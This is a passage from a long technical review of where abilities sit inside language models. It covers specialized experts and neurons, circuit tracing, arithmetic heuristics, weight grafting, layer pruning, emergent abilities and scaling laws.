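Switch Transformer's functional experts were mildly specialized. Neurons that predict a given kind of function were about 1.5 or 1.6 times as common in them as they would be if spread evenly. In T5, the ratio was between 2.0 and 3.3, perhaps because MoEfication formed T5's groups from neurons that were already correlated.

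Zhang and colleagues also restricted the router in the last four layers to experts that were functional for a task, or to an equal number that were not, and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on that task. Average performance across seven tasks was 74.5 with the functional experts, only 1.7 points higher than the 72.8 with the others, and 73.2 with no restriction. The model could have adapted to the restriction during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the original model relied on the functional experts.

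A more basic reason not to expect an expert for entailment is that the router chooses experts separately for each token. Xiao and colleagues observe that this encourages experts to learn general, fundamental abilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs one shared expert and six others per layer for each token, so a 30-token question could use up to 181 of a layer's 385 experts. An expert could specialize in punctuation, names or lines of code and contribute a little to hundreds of tasks.

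Part of an expert's apparent specialization may also come from the kind of token it receives, as inneratom-ai's clustering test suggested. The Switch Transformer evidence is old and covers only 16 experts per layer, so it can't show whether experts have narrower functions in current models, which have many more of them.

### Seven functions in two chat models

Xiao and colleagues repeated the search for specialized neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two chat models from 2024. They collected 1,000 conversations for each of seven functions: coding, mathematics, linguistic analysis, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over each conversation, then used average precision to score how well this value distinguished one function from the others.

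A neuron unrelated to a function would score about 0.14, because one conversation in seven involves that function. Most neurons scored close to this chance level, but the best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8 in most layers.

Xiao and colleagues then set the top 5% of neurons for one function (roughly 23,000 in Llama) to zero and measured perplexity on all seven kinds of conversation. Perplexity generally rose most on the kind that matched the function. The two clear exceptions were Llama's knowledge neurons and Mistral's translation neurons, whose removal hurt performance on every kind. The researchers suspect that these two sets included neurons active on almost any input. The top sets for different functions were largely distinct, although those for translation and linguistic analysis shared more neurons than expected by chance.

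These results support specialization but give little evidence that each group works as a unit. Each set contains only the top-ranked neurons, and nothing shows that they are connected or fire together. The labels also mix abilities with types of text. A neuron that responds to brackets and semicolons would score well on coding, and removing it would raise perplexity on code, even if it didn't help solve any programming problem. Xiao and colleagues note that coding, mathematics and translation involve text very unlike ordinary English. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems would better test whether the neurons carry the ability.

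### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Circuit tracing starts from a specific answer and asks which neurons produced it. Arora and colleagues began with an easy ability, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, in Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Let D be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Each neuron gets an attribution, an estimate of how much of the change in D passes through it:

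attribution = (activation in the first sentence − activation in the second) × slope of D

The slope is how fast D rises as the neuron's activation rises. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "parents" and 0.5 after "parent", and the slope is 0.2, its attribution is 0.3.

Ordinary slopes are unreliable here because the model contains many curved functions. Arora and colleagues therefore use RelP, which calculates the slopes on a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output for the sentence in question, but it holds constant the attention weights, the factors that rescale the stream, and the multiplier inside the Swish curve, so that only sums and products remain.

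The products in gated neurons need one more correction. Suppose the stream is a single number x and the two factors of a gated neuron are 2x and 3x. The activation is 6x² and its slope is 12x, so multiplying x by the slope gives 12x², twice the activation. RelP halves the slope at every such product so that the attributions add up to the right total. RelP takes one backward pass, while the usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages slopes over several steps and took ten passes in these experiments.

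Arora and colleagues averaged the attributions over 300 sentence pairs, kept the neurons with the highest values, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They scored the result on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (D with the circuit − D with no neurons) / (D with the full model − D with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If D is 4.0 for the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They then replaced only the circuit's activations with averages and calculated the same ratio, which should now be close to zero. This second test is needed because a circuit with duplicates elsewhere in the model could score 1 on the first test even if the model performed just as well without it.

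About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The attention heads ran normally throughout.

Different neurons in the circuit matter at different words. In a sentence beginning "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" are generally in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. One of them responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons are in the last layers and relate to the form of the upcoming verb.

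#### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

Earlier researchers had found that circuits of neurons needed to be far larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues trace this difference to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of each feed-forward layer's output as neurons. Using the layer's hidden units instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the model applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes it more likely to use them as separate units. The second was to use integrated gradients as the attribution method. Replacing it with RelP removed the remaining difference in size.

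Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders and requires no extra training. This is good evidence that neurons are a practical unit for tracing circuits, but the main comparison covers only one grammatical ability, in sentences built from four templates. It doesn't show that a few hundred neurons would be enough for entailment.

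### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with substantial attribution and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into six clusters, four for the ideas of a capital, a state, Dallas and Texas, and two for producing a capital and producing "Austin".

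The researchers then multiplied the activations in each cluster by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except the one for "state". For instance, suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the cluster supplies the state and other neurons supply the request for its capital. However, these results make the circuit look tidier than it is, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and selected a strength for each cluster.

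Across 50 questions of this type, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could flip the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron only has to affect which kind of answer the model gives, and doesn't need to store any capitals. A single neuron can therefore control an ability that depends on many other neurons.

Some relations have no such neuron. When Arora and colleagues asked for opposites in nine languages, they found neurons for particular languages, for meanings such as "hot", and for qualities such as temperature, but no single neuron for the idea of an opposite.

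### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Arithmetic is the clearest example of an ability that no single neuron carries. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama-3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different arithmetic prompt and measured the effect on the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers do most of the remaining computation. In Llama-3-8B, a probe can reliably read the correct answer only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

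Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right. That makes about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the neurons to at least one simple rule. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether one of the numbers in the problem is even.

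Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the scores of certain answers. The first does this for answers from 150 to 180, the second for answers from 140 to 165, the third for even numbers and the fourth for numbers ending in 8. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score, 4, even though no single neuron adds to the score of that answer alone. By comparison, 160 and 168 each score 3. The real neurons have smaller and less regular effects, but these add up in the same way.

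Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the neurons that follow one rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally fell less on other sums. The model still got most answers right because several rules support each one. Switching off neurons from all the rules relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

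This also helps explain why the neuron circuits Li and Subramani found varied so much from one addition problem to the next. If each neuron handles a narrow range of sums, different problems should need different neurons. Someone who averaged over all addition problems could easily miss a neuron that is essential for a few of them.

Arora and colleagues later found the same kind of neurons with their own method. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 additions and looked for neurons whose attribution depends on the last digit of the sum. Every digit had at least one neuron that separated its sums from the rest with a score of 0.9 or better, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which would be of little use for decimal addition, and found none. The automatic descriptions of the digit neurons mostly don't mention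 last digits. For example, the description of a neuron that responds to sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents.

The arithmetic circuit developed gradually. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the rules present at the end of training already explained most of the circuit's performance at each stage. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the model first used a different method and later dropped it. The models they studied represent each number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama-3-8B) as a single token, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

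### Small changes that unlock an ability

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how few of these changes account for the improvement on a task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the same model in which Wang and colleagues found skill neurons, and copied a small selection of the new weights into the original model:

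grafted weight = original weight + mask × (fine-tuned weight − original weight)

The mask is 1 for selected weights and 0 for the rest. Panigrahi and colleagues started with the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the selection to keep accuracy high. They limited the selection to 0.01% of the model, fewer than 8,500 weights.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Original model with grafted weights |
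|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Entailment (QNLI) | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 81.8% | 78.0% |

The tiny graft recovers all of the accuracy on sentiment and at least 95% of it on the other tasks. Accuracy on entailment drops by 3 to 4 points, which suggests that entailment needs a slightly larger change.

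The same paper shows that the 8,500 grafted weights carry the ability only together with the other 99.99% of the original model. When Panigrahi and colleagues kept a selection of fine-tuned weights and set all the others to zero, the model could no longer do the task, even when they kept 90% of the weights.

The weights that training changes need not be the ones that carry an ability. Suppose the original model already works out whether one sentence follows from another but barely connects the result to the words "yes" and "no". Changing a few weights near the output could raise its accuracy from chance to 80%, while other weights would still do all the comparing. Wang and colleagues' soft prompts enabled RoBERTa to classify sentiment and judge entailment without changing any of its weights. In that case, training changed only the prompt, which is outside the model.

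More than one set of weights can be changed to teach a model a task. A method called BitFit trains only the constants that a model adds to its weighted sums, about 0.1% of the parameters, and reaches 87.8% on QNLI. Copying only these constants from an ordinary fine-tuned model doesn't work, so the two kinds of training reach nearly the same accuracy through different changes. The training algorithm also affects whether a small graft can be found. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a widely used algorithm, they found a small graft that worked well only if they had added a penalty on the total change in the weights.

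The changes can still be specific to a task. In a model fine-tuned on eight datasets at once, the selections for different tasks barely overlapped, and grafting one selection helped mainly with its own task and closely related ones, such as SNLI and MNLI, which both test entailment. This could be useful for adding or removing a skill. But reversing a small change to make a model "forget" a task probably leaves the underlying ability in place, and another small change could bring it back.

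### Do a few neurons store a fact?

Facts seem the most likely to be stored in very small groups of neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), by Dai and colleagues, proposed that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on a few neurons. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" weakened the model's recall of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it.

The search gives each neuron a score for its effect on the probability P of the correct word. If the neuron's normal activation is a, then

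score = a × average slope of P as the activation rises from 0 to a

A slope multiplied by the distance gives the total change, so the exact score equals P at the normal activation minus P at zero, which is the probability lost by switching off that one neuron. The method therefore misses neurons that have backups, as all one-at-a-time ablation does.

The number of knowledge neurons also depends partly on the procedure used to find them. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep neurons that score at least 20% of the highest value on at least 70% of the prompts for a fact, then raise or lower the 70% threshold until between two and five neurons remain. Because the procedure sets the group's size in advance, finding a small group isn't evidence that the fact needs only a small group.

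Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, it identified one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". So the method finds groups of neurons for this grammatical distinction that are as small as the groups it finds for facts. Changing the neurons shifted the probabilities of words but had only a limited effect on which word the model predicted.

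Niu and colleagues also set stricter tests for methods that edit facts, including ROME, a later method that changes feed-forward weights directly. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also agree that Canada is the country whose capital is Rome. An edit about who treats a toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". The methods did badly on both tests. The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns in how words appear together, and that these patterns should not be called knowledge.

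The conclusion about knowledge depends partly on what "knowledge" means. A model might store the link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" separately from the link from "Ottawa" to "Canada", so that editing one would leave the other intact. But even then, a fact in the ordinary sense, which holds in both directions, would take more components than the search finds. Shone and Dunlap's finding that recall of a fact depends on many neurons supports this. Dai and colleagues had noted that they tested only fill-in-the-blank questions and had not worked out how knowledge neurons interact.

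Specificity can be misleading here too, because neurons that do very little will always have little effect on other facts. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which extends the search to models that process images and text, reports that the neurons from one earlier method had the least effect on other knowledge but were also less effective at suppressing the target.

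### What a group adds to its best neuron

RoBERTa-base offers the best comparison, because researchers have measured its performance on the same tasks using one or two neurons, small grafts and full fine-tuning. The neurons are Wang and colleagues' skill neurons, one for each two-label task and two for MNLI.

| Task | Best one or two neurons | Grafted model | Fully fine-tuned model | Full model minus neurons |
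|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6% | 92.4% | 92.3% | 0.7 points |
| Entailment (QNLI) | 86.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% | 2.0 points |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 74.7% | 78.0% | 81.8% | 7.1 points |

The gap is larger on three-way entailment (MNLI) than on sentiment, as expected for a more complex task, but most of the MNLI gap comes from a difference in training. The skill neurons come from a model with tuned prompts. On MNLI they scored only about 2 points below that model, compared with 14 points below it on tweet sentiment. These figures suggest that the type of ability is a poor predictor of how much a larger component adds.

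For the other abilities, nobody has measured the accuracy of the best single neuron in a comparable way. A nearly complete circuit for subject-verb agreement takes 100 to 200 neurons, but the choice is between two verb forms, so a single late neuron might well predict it. The layer-23 neuron for capitals has a large effect on the type of answer but can't by itself determine which capital is right.

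Arithmetic should gain a lot from using more neurons, because choosing among 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits of information. A neuron that only shows whether the result ends in 8 supplies at most 0.47 bits, so many neurons have to contribute. A yes-or-no label takes at most one bit, which a single neuron can easily supply. Tasks with two labels may therefore seem to fit in one neuron because their answers are short, even when producing those answers takes a lot of computation.

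A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the form of the question, showing a model completed sums, half of them wrong, and searching for a neuron that predicts which are correct. If one neuron predicted this well, arithmetic would resemble entailment, in that many neurons would compute the answer but a researcher could read the result from just one.

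## Abilities of layers and whole models

A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B holds 14,336 neurons and 32 attention heads, so it is much larger than the circuits for verbs or sums. It is also the easiest component to remove, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and a researcher can skip one by passing the stream on unchanged. The model has only 32 layers to test.

### Grammar first, then meaning

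In the early picture of how language models work, the lowest layers deal with word forms, the next ones with grammar and the highest with meaning. Much of the evidence came from BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave probes the model's word vectors plus all the layers up to a chosen depth, and recorded how much each extra layer raised the score. They summarized the gains for each task as an average depth:

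expected layer = (1 × gain from layer 1 + 2 × gain from layer 2 + …) / total gain

If a probe scores 80 on word vectors alone, 88 with one layer, 92 with two, still 92 with three and 94 with four, the gains are 8, 4, 0 and 2, and the expected layer is 1.7.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, information about parts of speech appeared first, followed in later layers by phrases, grammatical links between words, who did what to whom, and finally which words refer to the same thing. Information about grammar was mostly in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them. The 12-layer version had the same general order, with each kind of information at about the same relative depth.

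This order holds only on average. For a sentence beginning "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto a place, and changed the label to an organization only after identifying Toronto as the one that got smoked. Many other examples needed only the first few layers, probably because shallow clues were enough.

### What the upper layers add

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no sign that pretrained models use their upper layers more on harder problems, as they should if those layers build complex results from simpler ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream falls sharply about halfway up. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it, but skipping layers gave stronger evidence. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on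 what later layers computed and almost none on predictions for later tokens, though it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions moved steadily towards the model's final prediction from about the midpoint on. They conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

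Harder mathematics problems and questions with more steps didn't shift the computation to later layers, though the test used only 20 examples per level of difficulty and could have missed a small shift. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that models of different sizes don't make full use of their depth, whatever the training method or the difficulty of the task, but it reports that its measures are somewhat unstable.

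One possible explanation is that many layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n the expected squared error of a single estimate. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss due to limited depth is also roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Going from 40 layers to 80 would halve that part, and halving it again would take 160. Extra layers can therefore help without adding a new kind of computation.

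In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. They gave models short family stories and varied the number of relationships the models had to combine. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer became readable with the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The effect was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task, so the transformer design does not force models to use their depth in a fixed way.

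The two studies' results may differ because Curth and colleagues looked only at one-token answers, while Csordás and colleagues averaged over answers of several tokens. Curth and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as limited. It shows that some models use more layers on harder problems, but not that depth explains most of their ability to reason.

### Which abilities fail first when layers go

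Csordás and colleagues recount that earlier researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. With the same layers removed, the model lost its ability to do mathematics. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, looked for the layers that mathematics depends on by removing layers one at a time.

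| Task | Model | Where removing one layer did most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the value that goes with a key | Llama-3.1-8B | First few layers |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA) | Llama-3.1-8B | Early and middle layers, with small losses |
| Mathematics word problems with written steps (GSM8K) | Qwen3-8B | Particular layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |

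Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. However, their own results suggest that the scoring method explains part of this contrast. On MMLU, only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and deeper layers also substantially hurt performance when the model had to write its answers to the same questions. The first three tasks in the table used probabilities and GSM8K used written answers, so the comparison changes both the ability and the scoring method.

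When removing a layer sharply reduces an ability, that ability may depend on only part of the layer. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing just one attention head cut accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points for certain heads, but did little or no harm for most of the others.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested arithmetic without requiring a long answer. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially. In a word problem, a model with missing layers correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Code also got worse, partly because models closed brackets with the wrong kind. Summaries worsened much less, except when removing a layer made the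 model's text degenerate in general.

Arithmetic, code syntax and multi-step mathematics are therefore the first abilities to suffer, and they are also hard to restore. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and trained the remaining ones on answers from the full model. The smaller model kept nearly 90% of the original score on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing code, solutions or summaries. Some classification answers are right by chance, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks. If a full model scores 70% on four-option questions, a smaller model that keeps 90% of that score keeps only 84% of the margin over guessing.

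Training specifically on GSM8K didn't close the gap either. A Llama model with missing layers went from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. A Qwen model with missing layers went from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. These results show that the missing layers helped the models solve the problems and that moderate retraining can't fully make up for their loss, but they don't rule out that a model with fewer layers could learn the task.

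### Abilities that appear with size

Some abilities seem to appear only in models above a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a typical graph, performance stays near chance as models grow, then climbs abruptly. The models in the survey are now old, but the examples started a dispute that continues.

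| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Mathematics word problems with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |

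The last row shows why these figures aren't minimum sizes. With the right training, a model over 4,000 times smaller than the largest GPT-3 benefited from writing out the steps of a harder sum. Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold for an ability depends on factors such as the quality of the training data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar example, in which models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when prompts told them to work step by step, though the models themselves had not changed. An apparently new ability may also be a combination of existing ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the view of Lu and colleagues that these abilities result from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

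### How exact-match scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. Then

probability that the whole answer is right = pⁿ

The table applies this to a ten-token answer from each of six imaginary models, listed in order of size. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten tokens are right.

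| Model | Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| 6 (largest) | 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by 9 or 10 points at every step. Exact-match accuracy rises by less than 11 points over the first three steps combined, then by about 80 over the last two. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, the smallest model would have a 91% chance of getting none right and appearing to have no ability.

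Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used a larger test, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

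This explanation is convincing for many of the jumps, but a jump in exact-match accuracy can still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten. The formula also fails if errors cluster, for example because a model has either learned the method for a sum or hasn't.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists some tasks on which performance still jumps when the scoring method is changed, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticizes the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total improvement by the median step between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% rise 85 points in total with a median step of 10, so the measure is 8.5. This is below the cut-off for emergence, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points.

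### Loss thresholds and lucky runs

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed relating a model's abilities to its loss instead of its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. When they plotted test scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curves, so a small model that had trained for longer did as well as a larger model with the same loss.

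On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous scores, including the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. The value 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, since both affect the average loss. The result makes size less important in itself, because adding parameters is only one way to lower the loss, but it doesn't explain what changes inside the model at the threshold.

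Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. They trained hundreds of small transformers that differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump. Some models succeeded with only three layers, well below the size at which success became the most common result.

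The same split appeared in language models. The researchers gave 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights in the last attention layer and output matrix, then trained them further on news text and some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, one group scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored 25% or more. The copies' losses also formed two groups, so the scoring cut-off didn't cause the split. A jump on MMLU may therefore partly reflect learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, a much narrower ability than the test is meant to measure.

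In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as an ability appeared. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

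For each ability, the study compared the last saved copy of a model without it and the first saved copy with it. Imposing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy on the earlier one was enough to bring out the ability early and recover most of the gain in the probability of the right answer. The two copies were close together in training, so the rest of the earlier model may already have been nearly ready. Still, the earlier model lacked the ability because it hadn't yet learned a few attention patterns.

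### Training a narrow skill or cutting it out

If an ability needs only part of a large model, it might be possible to build a small model with only that ability. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested both training a model on the narrow skill from the start and removing everything else from a general model.

For the first, they used small networks and an artificial task that extends the earlier example of neurons A and B. The network receives 64 bits and must determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Four simple skills each depend on a different set of four bits, and a composite skill depends on all 16. The composite skill was learned by 27 of the 40 networks trained on both it and the simple skills, but by none of the 40 trained on it alone, within two billion examples.

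A network that learns the composite skill directly has to find the right 16 bits among about 490 trillion possible sets. A simple skill has only 635,376 possible sets of four bits. Once a network has the four simple results, it can combine them just as it combines four bits. Depth helped with this, as only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite skill, and those 19 took much longer than networks with two. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but not that any particular language skill does.

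Removing a skill was also difficult. The researchers trained networks on two composite skills and removed the neurons that mattered least to one of them. After brief retraining, the networks could often recover some of the other skill, which means the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared depended on the random seed. Separating the skills worked much better when the researchers first trained the network on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero.

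For a more realistic test, they tried to make a small language model that specializes in Python code. They compared three methods.

| Method | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random weights | Needed much more data than pruning for the same size and loss |
| Distillation: learning to match a larger model's probabilities | Random weights, with Llama-3.1-8B as teacher | Also needed much more data than pruning |
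| Pruning: removing components, then retraining | Llama-3.2-1B | Needed the least new data |

Pruning has a large advantage here because Llama-3.2-1B had already gone through its general training. After moderate retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python, so pruning's success doesn't mean that the researchers had found the Python components. The remaining weights seem to have been a good starting point for learning, regardless of which ones were kept.

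Michaud and colleagues measured only the loss on Python text. They didn't test whether the smaller models could write working programs or whether they had lost other skills. Later work by Shrestha and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a low loss is enough to show that a model has kept its abilities. They examined a public model whose makers had pruned half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilled the full model into the remaining layers using about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it kept only 49% of the original model's score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test, and it still had trouble with simple arithmetic. The makers reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code, so the damage may be reversible, but only with a lot more training.

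### Why needing a large model is not needing all of it

To test whether only large models have an ability, researchers compare models that were trained separately. To test whether the ability needs the whole model, they compare one trained model with and without some of its parts. An ability can be found only in large models and still not need the whole model, because size may help a model learn something that takes few components to carry out.

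Suppose a task needs one attention head to learn a particular pattern, and each head independently has a 1% chance of learning it. A model with ten heads has about a 10% chance of learning the task, while a model with 1,000 heads is almost certain to. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably conclude that only large models can do the task, even though one head is enough at either size. Real heads don't learn independently, and the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied needed several heads. But their larger models learned the necessary patterns more reliably, and only a few heads accounted for most of the sudden improvement.

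Size can also help a model learn the many simple skills that a harder skill builds on. Once the model has learned the harder skill, it may no longer need some of what it learned along the way to perform that skill. Mixture-of-experts models show especially clearly that a model can have components without using them, since most of their experts don't run for any given token.

The reverse inference fails too, because a trained model can depend on a component that a different model would do without.

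To show that an ability needs a whole model, researchers would have to remove many different parts, retrain what remained, and find that the ability never fully returned. Of the abilities here, solving math word problems comes closest to meeting this test, since models with missing layers recovered only part of their accuracy. But those experiments tried few ways of choosing which layers to remove and used limited retraining. Average loss over all text is more likely to depend on the whole model, because almost any component probably helps predict some of that text.

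## Scaling laws for knowledge, reasoning and expert size

Training models of different sizes shows how an ability depends on size, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to such results. The first scaling laws for language models predicted only the average loss over all text. Later ones predict performance on a specific ability, or include the size or number of a model's experts as variables.

### Two laws for total loss

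Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when neither data nor training time holds a model back,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, not counting the vectors for the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. A similar law for the amount of training data has an exponent of 0.095.

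Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with both variables and a floor to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens and E is the unavoidable part of the loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training.

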